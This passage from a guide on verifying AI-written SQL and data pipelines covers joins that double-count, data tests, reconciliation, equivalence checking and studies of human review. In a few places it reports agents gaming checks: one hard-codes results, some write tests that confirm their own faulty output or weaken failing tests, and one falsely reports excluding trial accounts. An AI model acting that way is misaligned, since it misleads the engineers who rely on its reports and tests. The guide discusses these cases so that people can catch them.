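Models have similar trouble with normalisation, which means splitting tables so that each fact is stored in only one place. It relies on functional dependencies, which are rules such as "each postcode belongs to one city". Data can disprove that rule by showing one postcode with two cities, but a thousand postcodes with one city each wouldn't prove it. Koh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?*, tested four open-weight models on schemas with deliberately introduced faults. The models averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 when given the dependencies, and 0.21 when they had to infer them from sample rows and written business rules.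 They also split more than half of the schemas that needed no change. These were fairly small models, and current assistants would probably score higher. Over-splitting still deserves attention in a data warehouse, where designers often repeat facts on purpose to keep reports simple.

*SchemaAgent* (2025) reported that a team of agents with separate roles produced better schemas than mainstream models did on their own, but Chakrabarti and colleagues could not get the released system to work in their setup. *On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling* (Félix, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 and GPT-5.1 with three prompting methods, one of which added a verifier, and concluded that neither model was reliable enough to design a database without human validation.

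The target schema often already exists, and the assistant has to work out which source columns correspond to it. *Schemora* (2025) describes doing this schema matching by hand as notoriously slow and error-prone. Language models help most where the meaning of a column matters. In *LLMATCH* (2025), methods based on them stayed accurate on both simple and complex schemas, even with models as old as GPT-3.5. In *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025), they beat an older matching program on hospital records, where the column descriptions called for domain knowledge. One of the paper's methods had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.62, so about a third of its proposed matches were wrong and it missed more than a third of the true ones. Newer models should do better, but the paper notes that real projects require people to validate the candidates, and that still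 seems right. If the shop's `order_total` includes tax and the warehouse's `sales_amount` doesn't, matching them is wrong even though the two columns have the same type and very similar values.

### When engineers disagree about a definition

The data can show whether `order_total` includes delivery charges, but the business must decide whether the monthly revenue report should include them and how it should treat refunds.

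In one case from the audit of ELT-Bench, the two versions of the growth "rate" (0.0441 and 4.41 for Aruba) differed by a factor of exactly 100 in all 178 countries that had a value. Both columns are internally consistent, and no query on the source data can show which one a reader expects. A data test that accepts only values between -1 and 1 would reject 4.41, but whoever wrote that test would already have decided to store fractions.

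Another column was meant to hold the number of matches each football team had won "in the 2010 season". Football seasons span two calendar years. The agent counted wins from 2009/2010, while the answer key used 2010/2011, and the totals matched for only about 40% of the teams. Ruch Chorzów had 16 wins in one version and 10 in the other. FC Paços de Ferreira had 8 in both, so an engineer who checked only that team could have approved either version.

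Comparing whole columns can mislead too. For the flag that marked posts by "the most influential user", two natural readings are the user with the most posts and the user with the highest reputation. These were different people, who wrote 1,720 and 1,204 of the 91,966 posts respectively. The two versions of the column would agree on 97% of rows because nearly every row is zero in both, but they would have no flagged posts in common.

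Zanoli and colleagues also measured how often experts agree on such columns. Three data engineers wrote SQL for the 30 columns with faulty reference values. They had the column descriptions, the source schemas and the data, but did not see the answer key or each other's work. On average, two engineers produced the same values for 57.8% of the columns, with pairs ranging from 46.7% to 70.0%. For six columns, all three results differed.

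These 30 columns were about 1% of the benchmark's total, and the team had picked them because something was wrong with them, so the figure is weak evidence of how often engineers disagree over ordinary columns. It may also include plain mistakes, because the comparison allowed for differences in format but otherwise required identical values, and a slip in one engineer's join would have counted as a disagreement. Still, the engineers were competent and had full access to the data, but they had nobody to ask what the columns were for.

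A reviewer in that position who rejects the assistant's query because she would have written it differently is choosing another definition, not correcting an error. Some review is a decision about meaning. Tests can't settle it, and someone with the authority to make that decision should do so.

### Data contracts

A team can avoid repeating a decision for every change by recording it where both people and programs will use it. One such place is a data contract, an agreement between the team that produces a dataset and the teams that use it. It typically covers the grain, keys, types and permitted missing values, what each column means, who owns the data, and how much notice the owner gives before changing it. A contract for the shop's shipments might specify that a row is one parcel, that `postcode` is text, and that an empty `delivered_at` means the carrier has not confirmed delivery.

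A program can enforce the structural part of the contract, for example by refusing a load that contains the same parcel twice. It can't check whether an empty `delivered_at` means what the contract says, but an assistant can read that definition before it writes a query, and the person reviewing the query can read it too.

An experiment by Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, suggests that enforcement shouldn't depend on the assistant. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write database updates that six rules should have governed, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. When the prompt left out the rules, none of the 60 updates checked any of them. When the prompt listed all six, the results were erratic:

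| What the update did | Updates out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Changed nothing if a rule would be broken, without an error | 40 |
| Checked the rule and raised an error | 15 |
| Checked nothing | 4 |
| Empty response | 1 |

Some of the 15 updates that raised an error could still have broken a rule if two of them had run at the same time. Kalumin and Deshpande inspected the SQL but did not measure failures in a live system. Single updates to an application database also differ from nightly loads into a warehouse. But the 40 silent refusals would cause trouble in a pipeline too, since a load that skips rows without raising an error looks like a success.

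They argue for declaring such rules once, in the database, and for trying out a new rule before enforcing it. During the trial, the system would raise an alert whenever data broke the rule but still let the data through. The shop could run alerts on "one shipment per order" for a few months to learn how often the assistant's assumption fails, without blocking any deliveries. Where writes don't all go through one system, as in many analytical stores, they suggest a separate monitor that can quarantine suspect data or keep it out of reports. Their prototype covers only part of this design. Many cloud warehouses accept a primary key declaration without enforcing it, so a team that puts one in its contract usually needs a data test as well.

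### Semantic layers

Contracts describe datasets, but many disputes are about figures people calculate from them. Stancil describes a company where marketing, sales and engineering each define an "account" differently. A semantic layer is a shared set of definitions for such figures. It records each metric, the dimensions people can group it by, such as city or month, and how the tables connect. The assistant chooses a metric and dimensions, and a program generates the SQL from the definitions. Suppose the shop defines revenue as the total of paid orders, counting each order once. An assistant asked for "revenue by city in March" then uses that definition and doesn't write the join that produced €250.

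Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, compared this approach with letting models write SQL freely. Both researchers work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. They used a public test about a fictional insurance company, and each model answered its 11 questions 20 times. They started with the original tables, then had a language model add three more, meant to let the layer answer all 11 questions.

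| Tables | Model | Semantic layer | Free SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 64.5% |
| Original | GPT-5.3 Codex | 72.7% | 64.5% |
| With three added | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% | 90.0% |
| With three added | GPT-5.3 Codex | 100% | 84.1% |

On the original tables, the layer could handle 8 of the 11 questions, and both models got those right every time they used it. The other three needed more joins than the layer supports, so it scored zero on them. When the models wrote SQL freely, Sonnet was right 62.5% of the time on the eight questions and 70% of the time on the other three, while Codex was right 51.2% and 100% of the time.

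Ganz and Perigaud put more weight on how the two methods fail. A question outside the layer's scope produces an error message, whereas free SQL can return a plausible wrong number. This is a strong argument for using the layer for figures that go to a board or an auditor. But Ganz and Perigaud go too far in saying that the layer never silently returns wrong data, because an assistant can still pick the wrong metric, such as orders placed instead of orders paid, and the layer will calculate it as defined. Sonnet failed in 4 of its 220 attempts with the layer and the added tables. In a preliminary test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed about one time in eight on questions the layer could answer. Ganz and Perigaud do not say whether these failures were error messages or wrong numbers.

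The three added tables made more difference than the choice of method. They raised the accuracy of free SQL by 25.5 points for Sonnet and 19.6 for Codex, while switching from free SQL to the layer on the finished tables added 8.2 and 15.9 points. These gains may be smaller elsewhere, because the tables were made for the same 11 questions used in the test. Free SQL also benefited from having the entire schema in the prompt, an advantage it would lose in a large warehouse.

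The language model that wrote the three tables also wrote their semantic definitions. A team could easily do the same, and every report would then rely on an assistant's guess at how to define revenue. If the guess is wrong, all the reports will share the mistake, so comparing them will not expose it. The definition therefore needs approval from whoever is responsible for the revenue figure, which at most companies is someone in finance, not the engineer who reviews the SQL.

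## What each kind of check catches

After finance has approved a definition of revenue, the engineer still has to check whether the assistant's code follows it. She can use several kinds of automated check, and the errors each one catches depend less on the resources it uses than on what it compares the code with.

### One table, two faults

Consider a shop with 1,000 paid orders of $100 each, worth $100,000 in total. All of them have shipped, 50 of them in two parcels. Finance wants a table with one row per order that shows the order's value and when it shipped, and an assistant writes this:

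```sql
create table shipped_orders as
select
  orders.order_id,
  shipments.shipment_id,
  shipments.shipped_at,
  orders.order_total
from orders
join shipments on shipments.order_id = orders.order_id
```

Of the orders, 950 match one shipment and 50 match two, so the table has 1,050 rows and its `order_total` column adds up to $105,000. This is the same mistake as in the €250 query, but a 5% excess is much harder to notice.

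Finance then asks for each customer's city, and the assistant adds an inner join to `customers` on `customer_id`. Twenty of the orders came from guests, who have no customer ID, so the join drops them. If the engineer has already fixed the first fault by keeping only each order's first shipment, the table now has 980 rows and shows revenue of $98,000.

Taking each fault on its own, the checks perform as follows:

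| Check | 50 orders counted twice | 20 guest orders missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling and running the code | Missed | Missed |
| `not_null` on every column | Missed | Missed |
| `unique` on `shipment_id` | Missed | Missed |
| `unique` on `order_id` | Caught | Missed |
| Comparing total revenue with `orders` | Caught | Caught |
| Unit test with a split order and a guest order | Caught | Caught |
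| Row-by-row comparison with a correct earlier version | Caught | Caught |
| Minimum, average and maximum of `order_total` | Missed | Missed |

### Compiling and running

Running the SQL requires only the code and a connection to the warehouse, and it usually takes seconds or minutes. If it succeeds, the SQL is valid, the tables and columns exist, and the database could process the values it encountered. dbt Labs' *Validating dbt changes with dbt Wizard* warns that a successful compile doesn't validate the business logic or the results.

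Code that runs may also come with a misleading explanation. In an example from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), an agent reports that it excluded trial accounts, but its query includes them. An engineer who read the explanation but not the SQL would miss the error.

### Data tests

A data test needs a finished table, and each run takes one query. A pass covers only the rows in the table at that moment. dbt Labs recommends running data tests on production loads as well as during development, because the source data can stop fitting the assumptions behind the code.

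Finance asked for one row per order, and only `unique` on `order_id` tests for that. It returns the 50 order IDs that appear twice in the joined table. `unique` passes on `shipment_id` because the table's 1,050 shipment IDs are all different, so an assistant that chose its tests by looking for a column without duplicates would test `shipment_id` instead.

The query behind the built-in `unique` test also skips missing values, so a table with 300 missing order IDs can pass unless `not_null` runs too. According to dbt Labs' *About data tests property*, `relationships` skips them too. A test that every `customer_id` in `orders` exists in `customers` will therefore pass despite the 20 guest orders, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that an inner join between the two tables is safe.

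A `not_null` test can even pass on faulty code and fail on correct code. A correct version of the shop's table keeps the guest orders and leaves their city empty, so `not_null` on `city` fails. The inner join drops those orders, so the test passes. An agent told to make every test pass could therefore introduce the fault.

Tests that compare columns within a row don't detect repeated rows. dbt Labs gives the example of asserting that `order_total` equals the subtotal plus tax. That test would pass on all 1,050 rows, since each repeated row is correct in itself.

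Fivetran, a vendor of data-loading software that also promotes dbt Wizard, describes a validation agent checking a monthly revenue table. The agent found 103 rows with 103 distinct months, confirmed that a join to the accounts table had not duplicated any rows, and recommended `unique` and `not_null` tests on the month column. The join check was the most valuable of these, but the recommended tests don't repeat it. If a later change makes the join repeat accounts, revenue will be too high, but the table will still have one row per month, so both tests will pass.

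### Unit tests on hand-made rows

In a unit test, the author writes a few input rows and the output they should produce, and dbt runs the transformation on those rows. dbt Labs' *Unit tests* recommends this for complicated logic, code that has had bugs before, and edge cases not yet in the real data. In the guide's example, a check on email addresses rejects a valid address because of an extra backslash, and the unit test exposes the mistake before dbt builds the table.

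Three orders are enough to test the shop's table: one with a single parcel, one with two parcels and one from a guest. The expected output is three rows of $100 each. The assistant's first version returns four rows, and the version with the customer join returns two.

*Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) and *Grain Theory* (2026) are more pessimistic. Both call this kind of join a "fan trap" and say that unit tests on small data miss it. Their example joins sales by channel to sales by product, and the figures look right if each customer has only one channel and one product per day. The criticism is fair for a test whose author didn't think of a second product, but even a small test can catch the error if it includes a customer who bought two products on the same day.

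Queries written by AI provide good evidence for this. In *Bound to be Complete*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 271 such queries that were not equivalent to a benchmark's reference queries. For each one, their program looked for a tiny database on which it and the reference query gave different results. The program succeeded for 191 pairs with one distinct row per table, 257 with two, and 269 with four. However, these queries were fairly simple and a program chose the rows, whereas a person has to know that split orders exist before she can put one in a test.

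Unit tests take longer to write than data tests but take little compute to run. Their inputs never change, so they can't detect a change in the real data, and dbt Labs advises running them only during development. They don't support recursive SQL. For tables that grow by a batch each night, unit tests check which rows the code would add but not whether dbt merges those rows into the table correctly.

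### Reconciliation

Reconciliation compares a result with a total from somewhere else. An engineer can write it as a data test that returns a row only if the totals differ:

```sql
select 1
where (select sum(order_total) from shipped_orders)
   <> (select sum(order_total) from orders)
```

Comparing totals takes a single query, requires no knowledge of how the transformation works, and catches both of the shop's faults. But individual rows may still be wrong even if the totals agree. For example, the code could assign revenue to the wrong month without changing the total, so comparing month by month is better.

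Errors can also cancel out. If both faults are present and each guest order has one parcel, the table has 1,030 rows and revenue of $103,000. A test that tolerates differences of up to 5% would pass. If there were 50 guest orders instead of 20, the table would have exactly 1,000 rows and $100,000 in revenue. Comparing the number of distinct orders would still reveal the problem, because only 950 would be left.

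The comparison figure also has to come from a source that the fault doesn't affect. The query above can't detect orders that the nightly copy never loaded, because they are missing from `orders` too. A total from the payment provider could reveal them, but it will also differ for legitimate reasons such as refunds, fees and time zones, and someone has to work out how much of the gap those explain.

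*Grain Theory* objects that reconciliation may reveal a wrong total only months later and many transformations downstream, without showing which join caused it. This is a serious problem if a team reconciles only its final reports. An engineer who compares totals before and after each new join will know where the figures changed, though this takes a few more queries.

### Comparing old and new output

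When an assistant changes an existing transformation, the engineer can run the old and new versions on the same data, match their rows by key, and list every row that was added, removed or changed. If the shop already had a correct table of 1,000 orders and the assistant only had to add a shipping date, the comparison would list the 50 extra rows. After the customer join, it would list the 20 missing orders. The engineer can learn much more about a fault from these rows than from a wrong total.

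The comparison shows exactly what a change did to the current data, but it doesn't show that the old version was right. If somebody introduced the double counting a year ago, both versions contain it, so the comparison won't reveal it. A new table has no old version to compare against.

Intended changes also make the result harder to read. If the assistant had to convert all the order values to euros, every row will differ, and the engineer could easily miss the 50 that appear twice. She can avoid this by stating in advance what must stay the same. dbt Labs' guide to validation includes a sample request that requires a table to keep one row per order and the totals of completed orders to stay the same.

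dbt Wizard compares development results with production only at its "heavy" level of validation. At the default "medium" level, it compiles the code, runs the relevant tests, builds the changed tables in a development area and checks what depends on them. If the shop's only tests were `not_null` and `unique` on `shipment_id`, the medium level would probably report no problem with the $105,000 table.

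Heavy validation takes more computing time because it has to build the new table and then read both versions. Looking at a sample takes less but is much more likely to miss errors. An engineer who inspects ten of the shop's orders at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the split ones.

### Profiling distributions

Profiling means summarising the values in a column, for example by counting the missing ones or listing the most frequent. Unlike the other checks, it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer beforehand, so it can turn up problems that nobody anticipated.

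dbt Labs' *A Dispatch from the Jagged Frontier of Analytics Engineering* describes such a problem from April 2026. An employee was studying how people used the company's MCP server, which gives AI agents access to dbt projects. He asked an agent to group the logged events into sessions, meaning stretches of activity by one user without a long pause. The agent wrote the whole transformation in one attempt, and the session logic was sound.

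The trouble was that the event log and the company's analytics tables both had a user ID field, but the values meant different things. IDs in the log could repeat across separate customer environments, so the analytics tables used a new ID calculated from the original ID and its environment. This was not in the code or the documentation, and only people who had worked on those systems or had seen the IDs collide in production knew about it.

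The agent's SQL was clean and passed all the tests, but its joins were wrong. The dbt Labs employee found the error by asking the agent for the distribution of user IDs, which showed that a few IDs appeared far too often. The agent could easily run this query, but did so only when asked. The employee estimated that an agent takes ten seconds to do a simple profile that would take him three minutes to write. This is a single anecdote, but a credible one, because dbt Labs sells agents for this work and has little reason to invent their failures.

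What the engineer profiles still matters. All the shop's orders are worth $100, so the minimum, average and maximum of `order_total` stay at $100 under both faults, but a count of rows per order shows that 50 orders have two rows. After the customer join, the number of missing customer IDs falls from 20 to zero, which looks like an improvement unless she knows that the shop has guest orders.

*Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) tested a tool that writes assertions about a dataset, such as that a column's mean and variance stay close to expected values. When the researchers deliberately damaged the data, these assertions caught 84% of the faults. They missed most of the faults that the researchers put into the code, which typically took effect after the data had passed the checks. The detection rate for data faults would probably be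 lower in nightly loads. A notebook with a fixed dataset allows narrow limits, but a shop's daily sales vary, and limits wide enough for the Christmas season would let many errors through.

### A second implementation

An engineer can also ask two people, or two agents, to write the same transformation separately, and then compare the results. This helps most when the second version works differently from the first. The shop's revenue from shipped orders doesn't require a join at all:

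```sql
select sum(order_total)
from orders
where order_id in (select order_id from shipments)
```

This returns $100,000, because it counts each order once however many shipments it has. The first version returns $105,000, so at least one of the two is wrong. Snowflake used the same approach to grade the hardest tasks in its benchmark, where hidden tests recalculate the expected result in Python.

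Agreement between two versions is weaker evidence, partly because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Two versions that both use an inner join to `customers` will both return $98,000. *Data Agents* (2026) describes a system that runs a generated pipeline on synthetic data alongside a reference interpretation of what the user wanted. The reference can come from a person or from the model's own step-by-step reasoning. A person's reference is the better safeguard, because a model that has misread the request will probably repeat the misreading in its reasoning.

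The method of comparison can also hide a difference. *SpotIt* (2025) describes the usual way to score AI-written SQL, which is to run it and the reference query on one test database and check that every row in either result appears in the other. This check ignores how often each row appears. If the shop's two versions returned only `order_id` and `order_total`, the faulty one with 1,050 rows would count as correct. Engineers often compare tables with SQL's `except` operator, which also ignores repeated rows, so they need to compare row counts too.

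Writing a second version roughly doubles the coding work. That matters less when an agent writes the code, but an engineer still has to investigate any disagreements between the versions.

### Proving that two queries are equivalent

Two versions of a query can return the same result on current data but differ once the first split order arrives. They are equivalent only if they return the same result on every possible database. This problem is undecidable, meaning no program can settle it for every pair of queries, so current tools look for a counterexample, try to find a proof, or do both.

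SQLution, a program built by Ding and colleagues, looks for counterexamples. It turns each query into a function that counts how often a given row appears in the result. For an order with *n* shipments, the shop's faulty join gives *n*, while the version without a join gives 1 if *n* is at least 1, and otherwise 0. A solver then searches for small tables on which the two functions differ. Here, one order with two shipments would be enough, and the engineer could inspect it herself. On the simple benchmark queries, a typical search took about 8 milliseconds.

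SQLution found counterexamples for 269 of the 271 pairs, using at most four distinct rows per table. Polygon, the best earlier tool, found them for 140, mainly because it supports fewer SQL features. But SQLution doesn't support window functions, which calculate a value for each row from neighbouring rows. Pipelines often use them, and the agent in the user ID case needed them to build its sessions. Also, when a search finds no counterexample, it shows only that the queries agree on tables up to the size searched. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) makes the same point about any finite testing budget, even with a solver.

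A proof that two queries are equivalent can cover tables of any size. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) translates queries into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The system proved 110 of 393 equivalent pairs in one collection and 26 of 35 in another. A language model that suggested further proofs, which Lean checked, added only three. An engineer therefore can't conclude much from a failure to find a proof.

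SeQLean also treats each table as a set, so duplicate rows count once. Gadgil and colleagues defend this by arguing that stored tables usually have keys and that people generally regard duplicates as errors. That is reasonable for source tables, but in a join partway through a pipeline, duplicates may be the error the engineer is looking for. If the shop's faulty and correct queries both return only `order_id` and `order_total`, their results are identical as sets on every database, so a valid proof in this model would certify the faulty join. Gadgil and colleagues plan to support duplicates in future.

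SeQLean also lets engineers state facts about the data, such as that a total equals quantity times price, and reports which of these facts the equivalence depends on. They could then turn each of those facts into a data test in their pipeline.

Checking whether two queries are equivalent is most useful when one is already known to be right, as when an assistant rewrites a working query to make it faster. For new queries, Gadgil and colleagues suggest asking a model for one fast version and one that is easy to understand. They think it unlikely that both would be wrong in the same way. That is plausible for slips in the SQL but less so for a misunderstood request, because both versions could leave out guest orders for the same reason and still be equivalent. The two collections they used consist of query rewrites, so their results don't test this claim. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under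 Changing Business Semantics* instead compares queries with business definitions that someone has approved and written in executable form, so at least one side of the comparison is trustworthy.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Agents can write tests as easily as transformations, and many teams will be tempted to let the same agent do both. Suppose the shop's engineer asks the assistant to test its first version. The assistant queries the table, finds 1,050 rows with unique shipment IDs, and writes tests that check for exactly that, so they all pass. The agent in Noonan's trial that hard-coded the day's results did much the same.

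Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models solve Python programming tasks and kept the solutions that ran but gave some wrong answers. They then asked the same models to write tests, either in the conversation that had produced the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

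Tests from the new conversation detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the code. All five models did better without the code. Adding the task description to the code barely helped, which suggests the models relied mainly on the code once they had it. Asking them to reason step by step or verify their own tests did not close the gap. When asked to verify its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many as it did from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

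Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues left out the most obvious faults and kept the hardest remaining one for each task. They also used fairly small models and Python functions, so the difference between the two rates is probably more useful to a data engineer than the rates themselves. Still, tests written from the description alone missed three quarters of the faults, even though they ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average. Such coverage is a common measure of test quality, but it shows only that a test ran a line, not that it expected the right result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) likewise found that coverage was not a useful guide when models wrote their tests from faulty code, in part because such tests can assert the faulty behaviour.

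Checks that an agent runs on its own work have similar limits. Yan and colleagues counted 405 silent errors in an agent that already verified its work repeatedly. Their own system, which keeps more of the evidence from the data and adds validation while the code runs, reduced the number to 289 on the same tasks. That is a worthwhile improvement, but more than two thirds of the errors remained.

An engineer can avoid copying the code's mistakes by writing down what she expects before she sees the code or its output. For the shop, she might write that the table should have one row per order, that its row count and revenue should match `orders`, and that it should include guest orders with an empty city. She can turn each expectation into a data test in about a minute, and together the tests catch both faults. If she wants an agent to write the tests, she can give the request and her expectations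 to a new session that has no access to the transformation.

She also has to make sure the expectations stay unchanged when a test first fails, because an agent can make the test pass by changing it. dbt Labs recommends asking whether the code, the existing data or the test environment caused the failure, and its sample prompt includes an instruction not to weaken or remove the test.

Expectations written in advance still cover only what their author thought of. An engineer who doesn't know that two systems define user IDs differently can't write a test for that difference. But she could set a generous upper limit on the number of events per user. In the dbt Labs case, such a limit might have signaled a problem before anyone thought to look at the distribution.

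## How well people find errors in generated code

A data test covers only what its author thought of. Teams rely on people to catch the rest, by reading the SQL or by noticing something odd in the results. Researchers have rarely measured how well people do this for data code. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who use an assistant to answer questions with SQL. That is a smaller job than building a pipeline, but it requires the same judgement about joins, filters and columns.

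### An experiment with 20 SQL users

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions about three databases covering books, geography and American legislators. They randomly assigned ten participants to use a commercial assistant that suggested tables and turned each question into SQL, which the participants could read, edit and run. The other ten wrote their queries by hand in Snowflake's editor. Ipeirotis and Zheng then ran every final query and compared its result with an answer key they had audited and corrected.

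| | With the assistant | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per query | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers that ran and looked plausible | 34 | 26 |

The assistant cut the time per query by 31%, according to a statistical model that limits the influence of a few very slow queries. Accuracy was 18 points lower with the assistant, but the difference is inconclusive (p = 0.08). If the two methods were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 8% of such experiments. The gap shrinks to 14 points without one participant's session, in which the assistant timed out on 11 of 12 tasks. The results make a large gain in accuracy unlikely, but they don't establish a loss.

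One task was to count authors named Adam. Four of the ten assistant users submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors such as Douglas Adams. It returned 39 instead of 21. Both numbers are believable, and nothing on the screen suggested a problem.

Both groups produced almost the same number of correct answers per hour, but the assistant group submitted about 2.4 plausible wrong answers per hour, compared with 1.2 for the people who wrote SQL by hand. These rates are based on the total time spent on queries, about 14 hours for the assistant group and 21 for the other group. The sample is too small to put much weight on the difference in wrong answers, but a company that counts only correct answers per hour would miss it.

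The people who wrote their own SQL got more than a third of the questions wrong, and most of their wrong queries ran without errors too. So an engineer who distrusts an assistant's query and rewrites it from scratch still has to check the new version.

### Satisfaction and confusion

Eleven participants, four of them using the assistant, recorded usable commentary as they worked. Their positive remarks did not reliably indicate that they had the right answer. Assistant users were right on 57% of the tasks where they said something positive and 38% of the tasks where they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. For people writing by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. One assistant user said a query was correct, then said they would "just verify it quickly".

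Expressions of confusion were more informative. Assistant users solved 31% of the tasks on which they sounded confused and 67% of the rest. People who wrote by hand solved 57% and 88%, respectively. These numbers come from very few people, and hard questions probably caused both the confusion and the mistakes. Even so, confusion about a query seems to be a better reason to keep checking than satisfaction is to stop.

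In both groups, participants spent longer on average on the questions they got wrong than on the ones they got right, so haste doesn't seem to explain most of the errors.

The assistant affected when people looked at the schema. Six of the seven recorded participants who wrote queries by hand browsed the tables first, while two of the four who used the assistant checked columns and joins mainly after seeing its SQL. Checking the schema afterwards saves time, but an engineer who first sees a schema through someone else's query may look only at the tables it uses. If the query leaves out a table of refunds, she may never learn that the table exists.

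Ipeirotis and Zheng conclude that the assistant shifted its users' work from writing queries to checking them. They acknowledge a simpler interpretation, that users produced less accurate queries and gained nothing from checking them.

### Why the experiment gives no detection rate

The experiment could not show how well users caught the assistant's errors, because nobody recorded the assistant's first version of each query. Users may have repaired many faulty queries, or they may have accepted most of what they got and broken some queries that were right. Ipeirotis and Zheng suggest that a future study plant wrong queries and count how many of them people catch.

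A team could try this on a small scale with errors from its own past work. It would also need to include correct changes, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The results are also hard to transfer to current pipeline work because the conditions differed. The assistant ran on GPT-4o in spring 2025, and newer models would get more of these questions right. People who accept every answer would then be more accurate without being any better at finding the remaining errors.

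Every question came with a hint that named columns and operations, in one case `MAX(COUNT(order_id))` for "most orders". The databases were also small and had descriptive names. Checking would be harder with a vague request and a warehouse of hundreds of cryptically named tables. On the other hand, participants were paid $100 however well they did, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer who has to explain a wrong revenue figure to finance.

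### Checking the procedure and checking the data

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professionals with data analysis experience judge analyses by Code Interpreter, an early OpenAI tool that wrote and ran its own code, in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* The participants could read the code and a plain-language explanation, and sort and filter the original, intermediate and final tables. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error.

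Participants began 41 of 52 checks with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. When they had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed it, they turned to the data, or stayed with it, in 17 of 31 cases, asking whether the numbers made sense.

Each approach exposed errors that the other could easily miss. Two people read the explanation of a flight analysis and saw that the analysis performed its steps in the wrong order. In another task, the AI had to list the five top-rated Nivea products but overlooked a separate brand called "Nivea Men". One participant saw in the original table that more than five products had a rating of 5, while the AI's list included products with lower ratings. The code alone would not have shown this error, because nothing in it indicated that the second brand existed.

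Some participants used general knowledge. One knew that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film, and another thought that 2,800 flights was a lot for one day.

The two faults in the shop's table of shipped orders show why an engineer needs to both read the SQL and inspect its result. In the $105,000 version, the SQL is an ordinary join on the right column, and an engineer who doesn't know about split shipments has no reason to object to it. But if she sorts the result by `order_id`, she will see the repeated orders immediately. In the version that drops guest orders, the result looks clean even though rows are missing. She is more likely to find that fault by reading the SQL, noticing the inner join and asking whether every order has a customer.

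People can also miss an error when they use the AI's own reasoning to check its output. One task was to find how many items bought in November customers had returned. The aim was to count distinct products, but the AI counted units. A participant went through the original data, but relied on the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The result matched, so the participant approved it. Tests that an agent writes from its own faulty code can miss errors for the same reason.

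The participants noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 checks, although 39 of the checks involved a faulty analysis. They therefore saw nothing wrong in at least five of the faulty analyses, and probably more, since some participants also raised concerns about a correct one. The conditions were favourable, because a tutorial with a deliberate error had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, they had no other work to do, and Gu and colleagues gave them a clear description of each question and dataset. However, they were not checking their own companies' data, where they would have known more about what to expect.

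### How researchers say they check

People seem to check less formally in their everyday work. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* collected 527 descriptions from scientists, most of them at American universities, of a recent task for which they had used an AI tool. Data handling, such as merging and reshaping tables, was the most common task. The 506 usable descriptions mentioned these ways of judging the result, among others:

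| Method | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a chart | 16.2% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |

Many people combined methods. Of the 121 descriptions of data handling, only 26 mentioned running the code and nothing else. One scientist made two small files for which the answer was easy to work out and ran the code on them, which is effectively a unit test. Others wrote only that they had eyeballed the result.

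The figures for tests and review are probably too low, because people described a single task and mentioned only what seemed worth reporting. In the same survey, 28.7% said they regularly used unit tests. Even allowing for omissions, most of these scientists judged the code by themselves, without a standard procedure.

People's confidence in their evaluations had little to do with how they made them. Those who described several methods rated their confidence no higher than those who described one. Confidence rose more clearly with trust in the tool and in one's own ability to do the task unaided. Experienced programmers were more confident in their evaluations than beginners, but they didn't report different methods or more of them.

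This doesn't prove that anyone was overconfident, because nobody checked whether the code was right. Someone who asks for thicker lines on a chart can see at a glance whether the lines are thicker, and respondents were more confident about charts than about other tasks. Still, the result suggests that a colleague's confidence is poor evidence of how thoroughly they checked. Asking what they compared the output with is more useful.

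One respondent said, "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". That habit would be risky in a pipeline. The shop's first revenue query takes a minute to read, but a transformation over thirty tables may take an afternoon. If many engineers behave like this respondent, they read least when mistakes are hardest to spot.

### Reviewing someone else's AI-written change

In many teams, an engineer who requests code from an AI system submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the project. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 reviewers from 31 countries described how they handle pull requests with human-written code and with AI-written code.

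About 65% of reviewers initially trusted the AI's code less. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Reviewers also relied less on tests when an AI had written the code. For human-written changes, 41% said tests of the risky behaviour most often convince them to approve, but only 24% said so for AI-written ones. The share who relied mainly on thinking through the critical cases themselves was 29% for human-written changes and 55% for AI-written ones.

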